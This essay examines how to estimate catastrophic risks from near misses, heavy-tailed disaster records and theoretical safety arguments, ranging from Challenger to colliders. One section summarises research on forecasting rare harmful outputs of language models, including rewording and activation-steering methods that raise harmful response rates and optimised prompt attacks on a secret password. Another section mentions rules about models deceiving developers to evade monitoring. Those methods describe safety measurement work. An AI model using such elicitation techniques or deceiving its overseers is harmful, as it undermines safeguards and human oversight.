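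In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described the normalisation of deviance, in which a group departs from its own standard, nothing bad follows, and the departure gradually becomes the new standard. Vaughan argued that the people involved were largely following their organisation's rules. This is more worrying than misconduct, because stricter obedience would not have helped.

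In an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman attacked this reasoning. On one flight the O-ring had eroded to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and officials concluded that they had a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the ring to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. Engineers design such a beam not to crack at all, so the crack shows that something is wrong with the design, and the uncracked two-thirds is not a safety margin even though the bridge is still standing.

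The damaged seals also contained a warning about cold weather. By the commission's count, heat had damaged O-rings on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

(7 choose 4) ÷ (24 choose 4) = 35 ÷ 10,626

or about 1 in 300. On the eve of the launch, engineers and managers argued mainly over the flights with damage, which had taken place in both warm and cold weather. The pattern becomes clear only when the 17 undamaged flights are included, because all of those were warm. *Challenger* took off at about 36°F, far colder than any earlier launch. (It is easy to find patterns after an accident, but Boisjoly and his colleagues had named this one beforehand.)

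NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure would allow NASA to launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that great care might bring the failure rate of solid-fuel rockets below 1 in 100, but probably not down to 1 in 1,000. The 24 successful shuttle flights were weak evidence for the managers' figure, since a shuttle with a 1 in 100 risk would complete 24 flights 79% of the time.

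NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before ending the programme in 2011 and lost two of them, or 1 in 68. The other loss was *Columbia* in 2003, after a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank struck its wing. Investigators found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the missions for which they had pictures. NASA had known about the foam for years but had come to see it largely as a maintenance problem, which was much the same mistake it had made before.

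### When airlines learn

Tinsley accepts that organisations sometimes ignore near misses because their leaders are dysfunctional, but thinks more basic psychology also contributes. If so, even well-run organisations should have the problem, and airlines are a good place to test this.

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied data on American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, they found that airlines learned from a near miss when it belonged to a recognised category of events that people knew had caused accidents before. Airlines tended to miss the lessons from other near misses.

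An example is Southwest Flight 1455, which landed at Burbank, California, on March 5, 2000. The pilots used a steep, fast approach that had worked before, although the runway was short for a Boeing 737. This time the aircraft went through a 14-foot-high metal fence, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. Investigators concluded that the accident would probably not have happened on a longer runway. Earlier landings of this kind had all looked like successes, so nobody had classed them as dangerous.

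Learning from near misses only after similar events have caused an accident, as airlines do, is a problem when no one would survive the accident. False missile warnings have never caused a nuclear war, so an organisation that learns this way might never take them seriously enough. Someone has to classify them as dangerous by working out what they could lead to, without waiting for an accident.

People can disagree about what even very good data mean. The airline researchers cite a study that used a month of surveillance records from four airports to find aircraft that came within three seconds of a possible collision on the taxiways, though no aircraft collided there that month.

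| Airport | Aircraft interactions | Within three seconds of collision | Per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 253,360 | 21 | 8.3 |
| New York JFK | 148,883 | 8 | 5.4 |
| Minneapolis-St. Paul | 64,607 | 6 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 16,433 | 5 | 30.4 |

Atlanta had the most close calls, 21, but a lower rate than Minneapolis or Memphis. The researchers ask whether Atlanta's total means that a collision is more likely there or that its staff are especially skilled at handling aircraft close together. The table doesn't show which is true, but at least everyone can see the same close calls, including those no pilot would have reported.

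### Noticing and reporting

Organisations can get better at noticing near misses. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* examined whether a "climate for safety", a shared sense that an organisation values safety, helps observers recognise them. According to Design World, the study, which Madsen co-wrote about NASA, found that recognition improved when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency, and also when they emphasised the project's significance. It is encouraging that such messages take little effort, but people who notice a near miss may still not report it.

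*Prevent or Report?* analyses one reason people don't report near misses. A firm usually learns of a near miss from an employee or contractor who was also responsible for preventing it. Paying that person a bonus for having few incidents gives them a reason to hide incidents, but paying them to report incidents weakens their reason to prevent them. People may also stay silent because they fear blame. *Resilience vs. vulnerability* (Jung, 2021) found that staff in radiation therapy for cancer do not treat or report all near misses equally. It links reporting to psychological safety, the shared belief that people can take risks such as admitting a mistake without being punished.

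To encourage reporting, the aviation industry investigates near misses without assigning blame. A fall in reports is then less likely to mean that people are hiding incidents, although it still might. Anyone who estimates risk from reported near misses has to ask whether the danger changed or people's willingness to report it did.

### Near misses in AI

Governments are now deciding which AI failures companies must report, and most of the rules are based on harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions of an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes events that nearly caused harm. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", which it defines by harm such as death, serious damage to property or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so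 near misses do not count.

California's law on the most advanced models, SB 53, is slightly broader. Stealing such a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. But when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, the deception can count before anyone is hurt, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York has adopted the same definition.

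Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that a developer may see the theft of a model but not what the thief does with it. A rule that requires confirmed harm therefore depends on information the developer does not have. International health rules avoid this problem for the worst diseases, since a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

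Gomez and colleagues wrote eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, including one for near misses, and applied them to ten cases. Five cases qualified for escalation, two for a lesser alert, and three for neither.

One alert concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into its exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which programs use to identify themselves. The harm was rated 2 to 3 on a five-point scale, but could have reached 4 or 5 if criminals had exploited the weakness. The case qualified for an alert as a near miss, but probably wouldn't have under a rule based on serious harm.

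The criteria excluded another near miss, in which the Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. No one had confirmed that AI played any part, and the accused already knew some toxicology, so excluding it may well have been right. But people using the framework must decide whether AI was a cause before they consider how close the event came to disaster, and investigators may not know whether AI was a cause until much later.

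In another discarded case, OpenAI's systems had flagged a user's violent conversations, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities before that user carried out a school shooting. The criteria excluded the case because AI was a possible way to detect the danger, not a cause of the attack. An airline investigator would probably want to know about such a failure, whatever its category.

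One criterion allows several small incidents with a common cause to count as one large incident. European financial regulation already requires this for computer failures, but SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and doesn't provide for adding incidents together. Looking at incidents together can reveal a common cause. For example, the effect of cold on the space shuttle's O-rings became clear only when someone compared all the flights.

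The exercise covers only ten cases, which the designers of the criteria chose and judged themselves, so it can show where rules might fail but not how often they will. It also depends on someone having reported the incident. Gomez and colleagues note that AI developers are the first to see most hazards and have the least incentive to disclose them. This is the conflict that *Prevent or Report?* describes, but across a whole industry.

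Some researchers propose requiring companies to report every incident and near miss. Sidhu and colleagues warn that this could burden both the companies and the officials who read the reports. The NRC handles this by requiring reports and then screening out most of them. No binding AI rules yet require near-miss reporting in general, so outsiders attempting a precursor analysis of AI would have to start without a reliable count of precursors.

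## Can small disasters tell us how likely the largest ones are?

Besides near misses, many hazards also cause disasters that most people survive. Historians have estimated the deaths in wars and epidemics going back centuries, and small events greatly outnumber large ones. A researcher can measure how quickly events become rarer as they get bigger, then extend that trend to sizes nobody has recorded. For the largest disasters, though, the estimate depends heavily on the exact shape of the trend.

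### Heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than exponentially as the size grows. The best-known example is a power law. If *u* is the smallest size that counts, the chance that an event reaches size *x* is

P(size ≥ *x*) = (*x*/*u*)^(−α)

where a smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. Doubling the size always divides the chance by the same number, 2^α, however large the event already is.

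Suppose that every event of some kind kills at least 10,000 people, and that 1 in 10 kills at least 100,000. If the tail is exponential, events become ten times rarer with each additional 90,000 deaths, so only 1 in 100 billion kills at least a million. If the tail is a power law, α must be 1, and 1 event in 100 kills at least a million.

A small change in the exponent also matters a great deal:

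| Exponent α | At least 100,000 deaths | At least 1 million | At least 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 25% | 6.3% | 1 in 3,500 |
| 0.8 | 16% | 2.5% | 1 in 53,000 |
| 1.0 | 10% | 1% | 1 in 800,000 |

In a record of 20 events, we would expect about five with at least 100,000 deaths if the exponent is 0.6 and about three if it is 0.8. Chance could easily produce that difference, but an event is 15 times as likely to kill everyone if the exponent is 0.6. More data improves the estimate slowly, because its standard error is about α/√*n* for *n* events. With 100 events and an estimate of 0.7, the 95% interval runs from 0.56 to 0.84, and the chance in the last column varies about 40-fold across that interval.

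If α is 1 or less, the distribution has an infinite average. The average of the recorded events therefore never settles, because sooner or later a new event is large enough to outweigh most of the others.

### Extreme value theory

Averages of many measurements tend to follow a bell curve, almost regardless of what someone is measuring. Extreme value theory gives a similar result for the largest measurements. If a hydrologist records the highest flood of each year, the distribution of those yearly maxima tends towards one of three families, which *Categorizing and Harmonizing Natural, Technological, and Socio-Economic Perils* lists as Fréchet, Gumbel and Weibull. Roughly speaking, the Fréchet family has a power-law tail, the Gumbel family has a thinner one, and the Weibull family has an upper limit.

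Researchers who study disasters often use a version of the theory that keeps every event above a high threshold, and not just one per year. For a large class of distributions, the amount *w* by which an event exceeds the threshold approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess > *w*) = (1 + ξ*w*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. A positive ξ gives a power-law tail with α = 1/ξ, and a negative ξ means that sizes have an upper limit.

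This is a reason to expect that wars and epidemics, which have little else in common, might have tails of the same general form. But the theorem describes what happens as the threshold keeps rising, without specifying how high is high enough, so analysts usually raise the threshold step by step and check that ξ stays about the same. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) found that a power law fits wars between states only above 7,061 battle deaths. Below that, the curve bends slightly, which may mean that smaller wars arise in a different way.

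### Wars, epidemics and reactors

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts from the years 1 to 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. They fitted the tail to the 331 with more than 25,000 deaths and estimated ξ at about 1.5, with a standard error of 0.12. This corresponds to an exponent of about 0.67, so the average appears to be infinite. The true average must be finite, because no war can kill more people than exist. They therefore used a curve that behaves like a power law over the range of past wars but falls to zero at 7.2 billion deaths, the world population at the time.

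For conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people, with each death toll scaled to today's population, the recorded average is 17.7 million deaths and the average of the fitted curve is 36.9 million. The curve's average is higher because it allows for enormous wars that have not happened.

Cirillo and Taleb also estimate that conflicts with at least 5 million deaths, not scaled for population, have occurred about 93 years apart on average. If such conflicts occur at random at that rate, there is about a 52% chance of going at least 60 years without one, so the decades without such a war since the mid-twentieth century are weak evidence that the world has become safer. The 2019 study of interstate wars similarly found that it would take nearly 100 more years of peace to tell a real change from good luck.

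In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) used 395 outbreaks between 1600 and 1945 to study intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world's population. A single curve with an exponent of 0.71 fits intensities that differ by a factor of almost 10,000, across many diseases. The number of epidemics per year was much less stable, varying ninefold, so they held the curve fixed and let that number change over time. They estimate that an epidemic as intense as the influenza of 1918 to 1920 would now occur about once in 400 years, compared with once in 91 years at the rate of that period. If new diseases emerged three times as often as now, the interval would fall to 127 years.

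In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extended the same curve to a pandemic that kills most of humanity. They estimate that the average wait for one would be less than 12,000 years, even if a vaccine or treatment became available after one year. An epidemic that killed half of humanity in a year would be about 90 times as intense as the 1918 influenza, the most intense in their record. With an exponent of 0.71, an event 90 times as intense is only about 24 times rarer. If the exponent changed to 1.5 just above the intensity of the 1918 influenza, it would be more than 800 times rarer, and the wait would be over 300,000 years. The recorded epidemics would fit either curve equally well.

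Nuclear power has a much shorter record. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) compiled 174 accidents and put a cost on each, counting each death as $6 million. The 2011 Fukushima disaster made up about 60% of the total cost. For accidents since 1980 that cost more than $20 million, they estimated an exponent α of about 0.55. With a tail that heavy, the largest event should typically account for about 1 − α of the total, or 45%, so Fukushima's share is not very surprising.

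Wheatley and colleagues' results changed a lot between versions. In 2015 they gave a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. In the version published in 2017, that period was 60 to 150 years, depending on the model. By then they estimated that Chernobyl and Fukushima together had cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined.

### Rare failures of language models

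A company may test a language model on a few thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. A failure that occurs once in a million queries will probably not appear in the test but will occur many times after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme value theory to forecast such failures.

A model's answers vary, so the same query can produce a refusal 999 times and dangerous instructions once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, *p*. They can therefore measure how dangerous a query is even if it has never caused a failure. They convert each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot the ten highest scores in the test against how rare each one is. The points often lie close to a straight line, and the researchers extend that line to rarer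 queries.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the most dangerous of 100 queries has a *p* of about 1 in 3,000, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a *p* of about 1 in 55. The natural logarithm of *p* has halved, from about −8 to −4. If that pattern continues, it halves again with each tenfold increase in queries, so *p* would be about 14% for the most dangerous of 10,000 queries and 37% for the most dangerous of 100,000. A developer could therefore foresee a serious failure from a test in which none occurred.

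Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the most dangerous query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time. They also fitted a standard curve, the log-normal, to all the scores instead of only the highest. That forecast was too low 72% of the time, because a curve that fits typical queries well can be badly wrong about the most dangerous ones.

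Both sets of queries came from the same source. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), Schwarzer and Niekum used the method on real users' prompts marked as toxic, to forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested.

They trace such errors to chance, to tails that curve away from a straight line, and to rare kinds of input that the test misses. In one experiment, a model has to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts are optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing no attacks, while a set of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. If ordinary prompts carry little information about how the model responds to attacks, no way of drawing the line can correct the error when the test contains none.

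Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the model itself to reduce the forecast error, and the squared error on new passwords fell by a factor of about 60. A model trained this way could learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. They checked for this in a larger model, which leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 longer replies before training and in none afterwards.

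Estimating *p* for a single query can take thousands of attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. To reduce the number of tries needed, they altered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the change. If the altered model gives a particular harmful answer 50% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time, each occurrence counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. This method matched the direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

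It also showed that rewording a question can greatly change a model's chance of answering it. When another model rephrased a question about spreading xenophobia, one model's chance of answering rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. Angell and colleagues could still predict the worst case among queries they had held back, but there were only a little over twice as many of these as there were queries in the test, so they extrapolated much less far than Jones and colleagues tried to.

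Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, extrapolated differently, from versions of a model that fail often to one that fails rarely. They started with a model that had received extra training to avoid some failure, such as writing insecure code. They reversed the effect of that training, and kept going past the original model, until the failure was common enough to count. They then measured how fast the failure rate was changing and followed the trend back to the trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, for failures as rare as about 1 in 100,000. The trend is only roughly straight, and it bends once failures are so common that their rate can hardly rise further, so the extrapolation has to start below the bend.

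These checks are possible because researchers can copy a model, make the copy worse and run it thousands of times, which nobody can do with a war.

### Where the trend breaks

The largest events may have a different cause from the rest. Wheatley and colleagues also looked at how much radiation nuclear accidents released, on a scale where each step is a tenfold increase. The accidents thin out steadily up to about 5, as a power law predicts, but four of them, Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and Kyshtym, cluster between 7 and 8. A power law fitted to the others predicts fewer releases that large than have occurred. Wheatley and colleagues call such events "dragon-kings", a term that *Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012) applies to a wide range of natural and social systems. Reactor accidents could become this large because, beyond some point, one failure causes the next and operators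 lose control. The evidence is suggestive but thin, since the fit used only 15 accidents and the statistical test gave a *p*-value of 0.04.

A break of this kind makes extrapolation too optimistic, but a ceiling on the size of disasters can make it too pessimistic. *Can a war cause human extinction* describes a power law that the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted to wars, which gives any one war a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing at least 8 billion combatants. There aren't that many combatants, so the power law can't hold at that size. The post's preferred estimate of the chance of extinction through war is about 6 in 100 trillion per year. If a new war starts every two years, the two figures differ by a factor of more than a billion, although both are based on the history of war. One commenter objected that overturning a probability as small as the second would take an unreasonable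 amount of evidence, which seems right.

Analysts can agree on the maximum possible death toll and still disagree about how likely tolls near it are. The curve that Cirillo and Taleb fitted implies that about 1 in 930 of the larger conflicts would kill at least nine-tenths of humanity. With an ordinary power law cut off at the same maximum, 7.2 billion deaths, the figure would be about 1 in 8,000. No conflict in their data killed more than 19% of the people alive at the time, so the data can't show which curve is better.

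The process that produces accidents can also change. Before 1980, the typical nuclear accident above the 20 million dollar threshold cost 283 million dollars, and the tail was thin. Afterwards, the typical cost fell to 77 million dollars, but the tail became very heavy. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the reforms after Three Mile Island suppressed moderate accidents without preventing extreme ones, although better reporting of small accidents may explain part of the change. Someone who tracked only the typical cost would have concluded that the danger was falling.

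Marani and colleagues left out epidemics after 1945, because vaccines and treatments had begun to end outbreaks early. Their figure of 400 years therefore combines today's number of epidemics with the deadliness of epidemics before modern medicine. For wars, the 2019 study found that a model in which nothing changes fits the record since 1823 well, but could not explain why it does so despite enormous changes in population, trade and weapons. That consistency is some reason to trust the model. But there has never been a large nuclear war, so past wars can't show what one would do.

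### Why extrapolate anyway?

People who refuse to extend the curve beyond recorded disasters usually end up extrapolating more crudely. If they plan only for the worst event on record, they in effect assume that nothing worse can happen. They make nearly the same assumption if they rely on the average death toll of past wars, which Cirillo and Taleb's figures put at about half the true average.

Disaster records also include causes that nobody thought of in advance. Engineers usually estimate reactor risk by listing the ways an accident could happen, as in precursor analysis, and they can miss some. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, a later study based on a large database of precursors, attributes 95% of the risk to external factors. Some nuclear experts object that accident statistics are meaningless because every reactor is different and the industry corrects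 each fault after an accident. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers' customers also differ from one another and learn from their losses, yet insurers still find stable patterns. This argument is good for losses that insurers see repeatedly, but weaker for a loss larger than any they have seen.

A war that killed everyone would also be only about 100 times as deadly as the worst war on record. The Second World War killed about 73 million people, and roughly 100 times that many were alive in 2015. With an exponent of 0.67, a war 100 times as deadly would be only about 22 times rarer than one the size of the Second World War. Jones and colleagues extrapolated to queries 100 times rarer than those in their test and were usually right to within a factor of ten. But they knew that their small and large sets of queries came from the same source, and nobody knows whether past and future wars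 do.

A fitted tail is probably most useful for events a few times larger than the worst on record, where different curves still roughly agree. Beyond that, it can show that a catastrophe is not absurdly improbable, but it can't give a precise probability. *How bad could a war get* concludes that being more confident about the tail requires asking what drives wars and how those causes change as wars grow. For example, the difficulty of supplying huge armies may once have limited the size of wars, but nuclear weapons can kill enormous numbers of people without huge armies.

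## How far can a scientific argument stand in for experience?

Small wars and epidemics happen often enough for researchers to extrapolate to large ones, but some feared disasters have no smaller versions. In early 1945 nobody had exploded a nuclear weapon, so no record of lesser accidents could show whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists building the bomb had to work out the answer from theory. Half a century later, critics asked whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth, and physicists again had to rely on calculation. The calculations indicated safety both times, but it is less clear how much anyone should have trusted them.

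### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear bomb might heat the air enough to fuse the nuclei of nitrogen atoms. That would release more energy and heat more air, until the reaction had spread around the planet. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) report in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at the Los Alamos laboratory, thought this very unlikely. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director of the bomb project, discussed the danger with the physicist Arthur Compton. By Compton's later account, they decided that they needed further experiments to rule it out. The first bomb exploded in July 1945, before anyone had measured the fusion rate.

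Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report the following year. When nitrogen nuclei fuse, they release energy, some of which passes to the electrons around them. Fast electrons give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the X-rays carry it away. The physicists did not know the true fusion rate, so they used one that was almost certainly too high. They assumed that any two nuclei that collided hard enough would fuse, and that each fusion would release as much energy as possible. Even so, the losses were greater than the gains at every temperature.

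The safety factor, the ratio of energy losses to gains, fell to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. That is a thin margin, but a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the estimate in the report's summary that reaching the dangerous temperatures would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. Even then, electrons would lose more energy to light, and the reaction would die out.

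Later work supported the conclusion. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the fusion rate and found it lower than the 1946 report had assumed. In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. Igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain. The largest bomb ever tested was 50 megatons.

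The 1946 argument that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere was good because it needed only an upper limit on the fusion rate. It was weaker in showing that its list of possible reactions was complete. The three physicists who made it left open the distant possibility of the air burning in some less simple way, and they asked for more work.

According to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, described in Nautilus, Compton would go ahead only if the chance of disaster was below about three in a million. Whether or not the story is accurate, a calculation made without the key measurement probably could not have supported so precise a limit.

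### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain the difficulty with a short formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument for safety is sound. A scientific report can give only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The probability that people need is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

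Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(*X*) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, which is a thousand times the stated figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term. The reader would get nearly the same answer if the report had said one in a trillion, or that the catastrophe was impossible. If the report had said 10%, the correction would hardly matter. The formula can also lower an estimate, because an argument that catastrophe is nearly certain might be flawed too.

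Ord and colleagues divide the flaws in a scientific argument into errors of theory, model and calculation. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because the theory of his day did not include radioactivity, which heats the planet from within. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The most relevant case is a model error at Los Alamos itself. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb, experts in a mature science who knew that lives depended on the answer, predicted that it would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

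The frequency of such flaws is hard to measure. In one analysis, journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, and the estimated rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get a drug dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

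None of these figures is exactly the one the formula needs. A rounding error doesn't necessarily invalidate a safety argument, so the 11% is probably too high. Retractions include fraud as well as honest mistakes, but leave out serious flaws that nobody has noticed. Physicists may also be more careful than the average biomedical researcher. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is therefore an informed guess, but 1 in a billion would be much harder to defend.

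### Colliders and cosmic rays

Critics of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), and later of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), raised three main fears. The first was vacuum decay. The second was that a collision might create a "strangelet", a clump of hypothetical matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it consumed the Earth. The third was a black hole that would swallow the planet.

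The usual reply is the cosmic-ray argument. Fast particles from space constantly strike the Earth and the Moon, many with more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions were dangerous, they would have destroyed the Moon long ago. Hut and Rees first used this argument in 1983, against vacuum decay. Ord and colleagues consider the argument flawed because it ignores observation selection effects. Experts missed this omission for RHIC's first five years of operation, although on Thomas's view there was nothing to correct.

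The argument has another gap. When a cosmic ray hits something at rest, whatever it creates flies onward at high speed and may pass through the Moon harmlessly. Particles that collide head-on in a collider could create something slow enough to stay. In 1999 Dar, De Rújula and colleagues tried to close this gap for strangelets by considering cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. Any strangelets created in these collisions would slow down and end up inside newly forming stars, which would then explode. From the number of exploding stars, the researchers put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of running RHIC. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%.

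Physicists' reasons for thinking that colliders posed no danger from black holes kept changing. Johnson (2017) recounts the history in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. In 1999 physicists stated that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that the LHC might make one if space has extra dimensions. CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, replied in a 2003 report that any black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which nobody has observed. In 2004 a pioneer of that theory questioned it, and CERN commissioned new work.

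In a 2008 paper, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave several arguments that black holes made in a collider would not endanger the Earth. They first argued that several physical theories all imply such black holes would evaporate rapidly. If black holes are stable after all, those with an electric charge would slow down inside the Earth, so cosmic rays would already have left some here, and the Earth has survived. A danger specific to colliders therefore requires black holes that are both stable and neutral, which seems unlikely on current physics. In case such black holes do exist, Giddings and Mangano also considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray. Any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also consume such a star quickly, but astronomers can see white dwarfs that are far too old for that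 to be happening.

Johnson reports that Mangano, in a talk, put the chance of one such white dwarf surviving in a universe with dangerous black holes below 1 in 10⁴⁰. This is the probability of the evidence if the danger is real, not the probability that the LHC will destroy the Earth. It would give a likelihood ratio of 10⁴⁰ in favour of safety if the model of how stars capture black holes were certain to be right. But suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is wrong, and that the star would survive in that case. The star then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving in a dangerous universe, and the likelihood ratio falls to about 1,000. Finding more old white dwarfs would add little, because the same mistake would apply to all of them.

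The LHC's operation since 2008 without a disaster doesn't settle the question either. In Giddings and Mangano's analysis, a stable black hole might take 300,000 years to consume the Earth if there is one extra dimension, so the case against that scenario relies on observations of stars.

### If the argument fails

The hardest number to find is P(*X* | not *A*), the chance of catastrophe if the argument for safety turns out to be flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it is for the LHC, so they work out how low it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider, and 6.5 billion people are at risk, the probability of catastrophe must be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(*X* | not *A*) must be below 0.15%. They think it would be overly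 bold to assume this without a further argument.

That seems too pessimistic for black holes. A mistake in an argument for safety mostly returns people to what they would have believed without the argument, and is not usually evidence of danger. A dangerous black hole would require extra dimensions of a suitable size, a failure of Hawking radiation and some way to lose its charge, all of which were doubtful before anyone looked at white dwarfs. Someone could reasonably give that combination much less than a 0.15% chance.

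On this reading, the formula limits how much one argument can reassure people. An argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed can divide a person's earlier estimate of the risk by about 1,000 at most. It could lower an estimate of 1 in 1,000 to about one in a million, or an estimate of one in a million to about one in a billion. The formula does not show which starting estimate was better.

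Further arguments can lower the estimate again, and Ord and colleagues recommend looking for independent ones. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is only 1 in a million. If one flaw in ten affects both, that chance rises to about 1 in 10,000. The NRC's analysts met this problem with water strainers that clog in the same storm. The layers of argument in the 2008 paper start from different physics, but the same two people wrote them, and two of the layers rely on knowledge of cosmic rays.

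Ord and colleagues also suggest having other people repeat the calculations and checking whether the theory correctly predicts smaller, more common events. They propose that one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real. Repeating a calculation can catch arithmetic errors but does little to reveal a mistake in the theory that all the calculations share.

### Does this justify alarm about everything?

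Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though no one can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They reason that, with no known way for a pencil to cause a catastrophe, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, so the two possibilities cancel. Colliders are different because physicists' theories suggested that they might make black holes.

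Some defenders of the LHC blurred this difference. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed said there was a minuscule probability that it "might make dragons that might eat us up", since quantum mechanics gives almost anything some chance of happening. Johnson calls this a straw man. The same theory gives a cigarette some chance of turning into dynamite, but that has no bearing on whether smoking causes cancer. The critics were worried about a particular mechanism, which the dragon remark did not address.

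Requiring a specific mechanism is still a weak test, because people can invent mechanisms. Ord and colleagues apply their formula to their own paper and show, perhaps by accident, how much one alarming view can raise a risk estimate. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the original estimate of one in a billion is right, a 10% chance that the true figure is one in a million gives an average of about one in 10 million. By the same arithmetic, a critic who claims a 10% risk and has a 1% chance of being right raises the total to at least 0.1%. Someone has to judge from the critic's expertise and reasons whether that chance is 1% or one in a billion.

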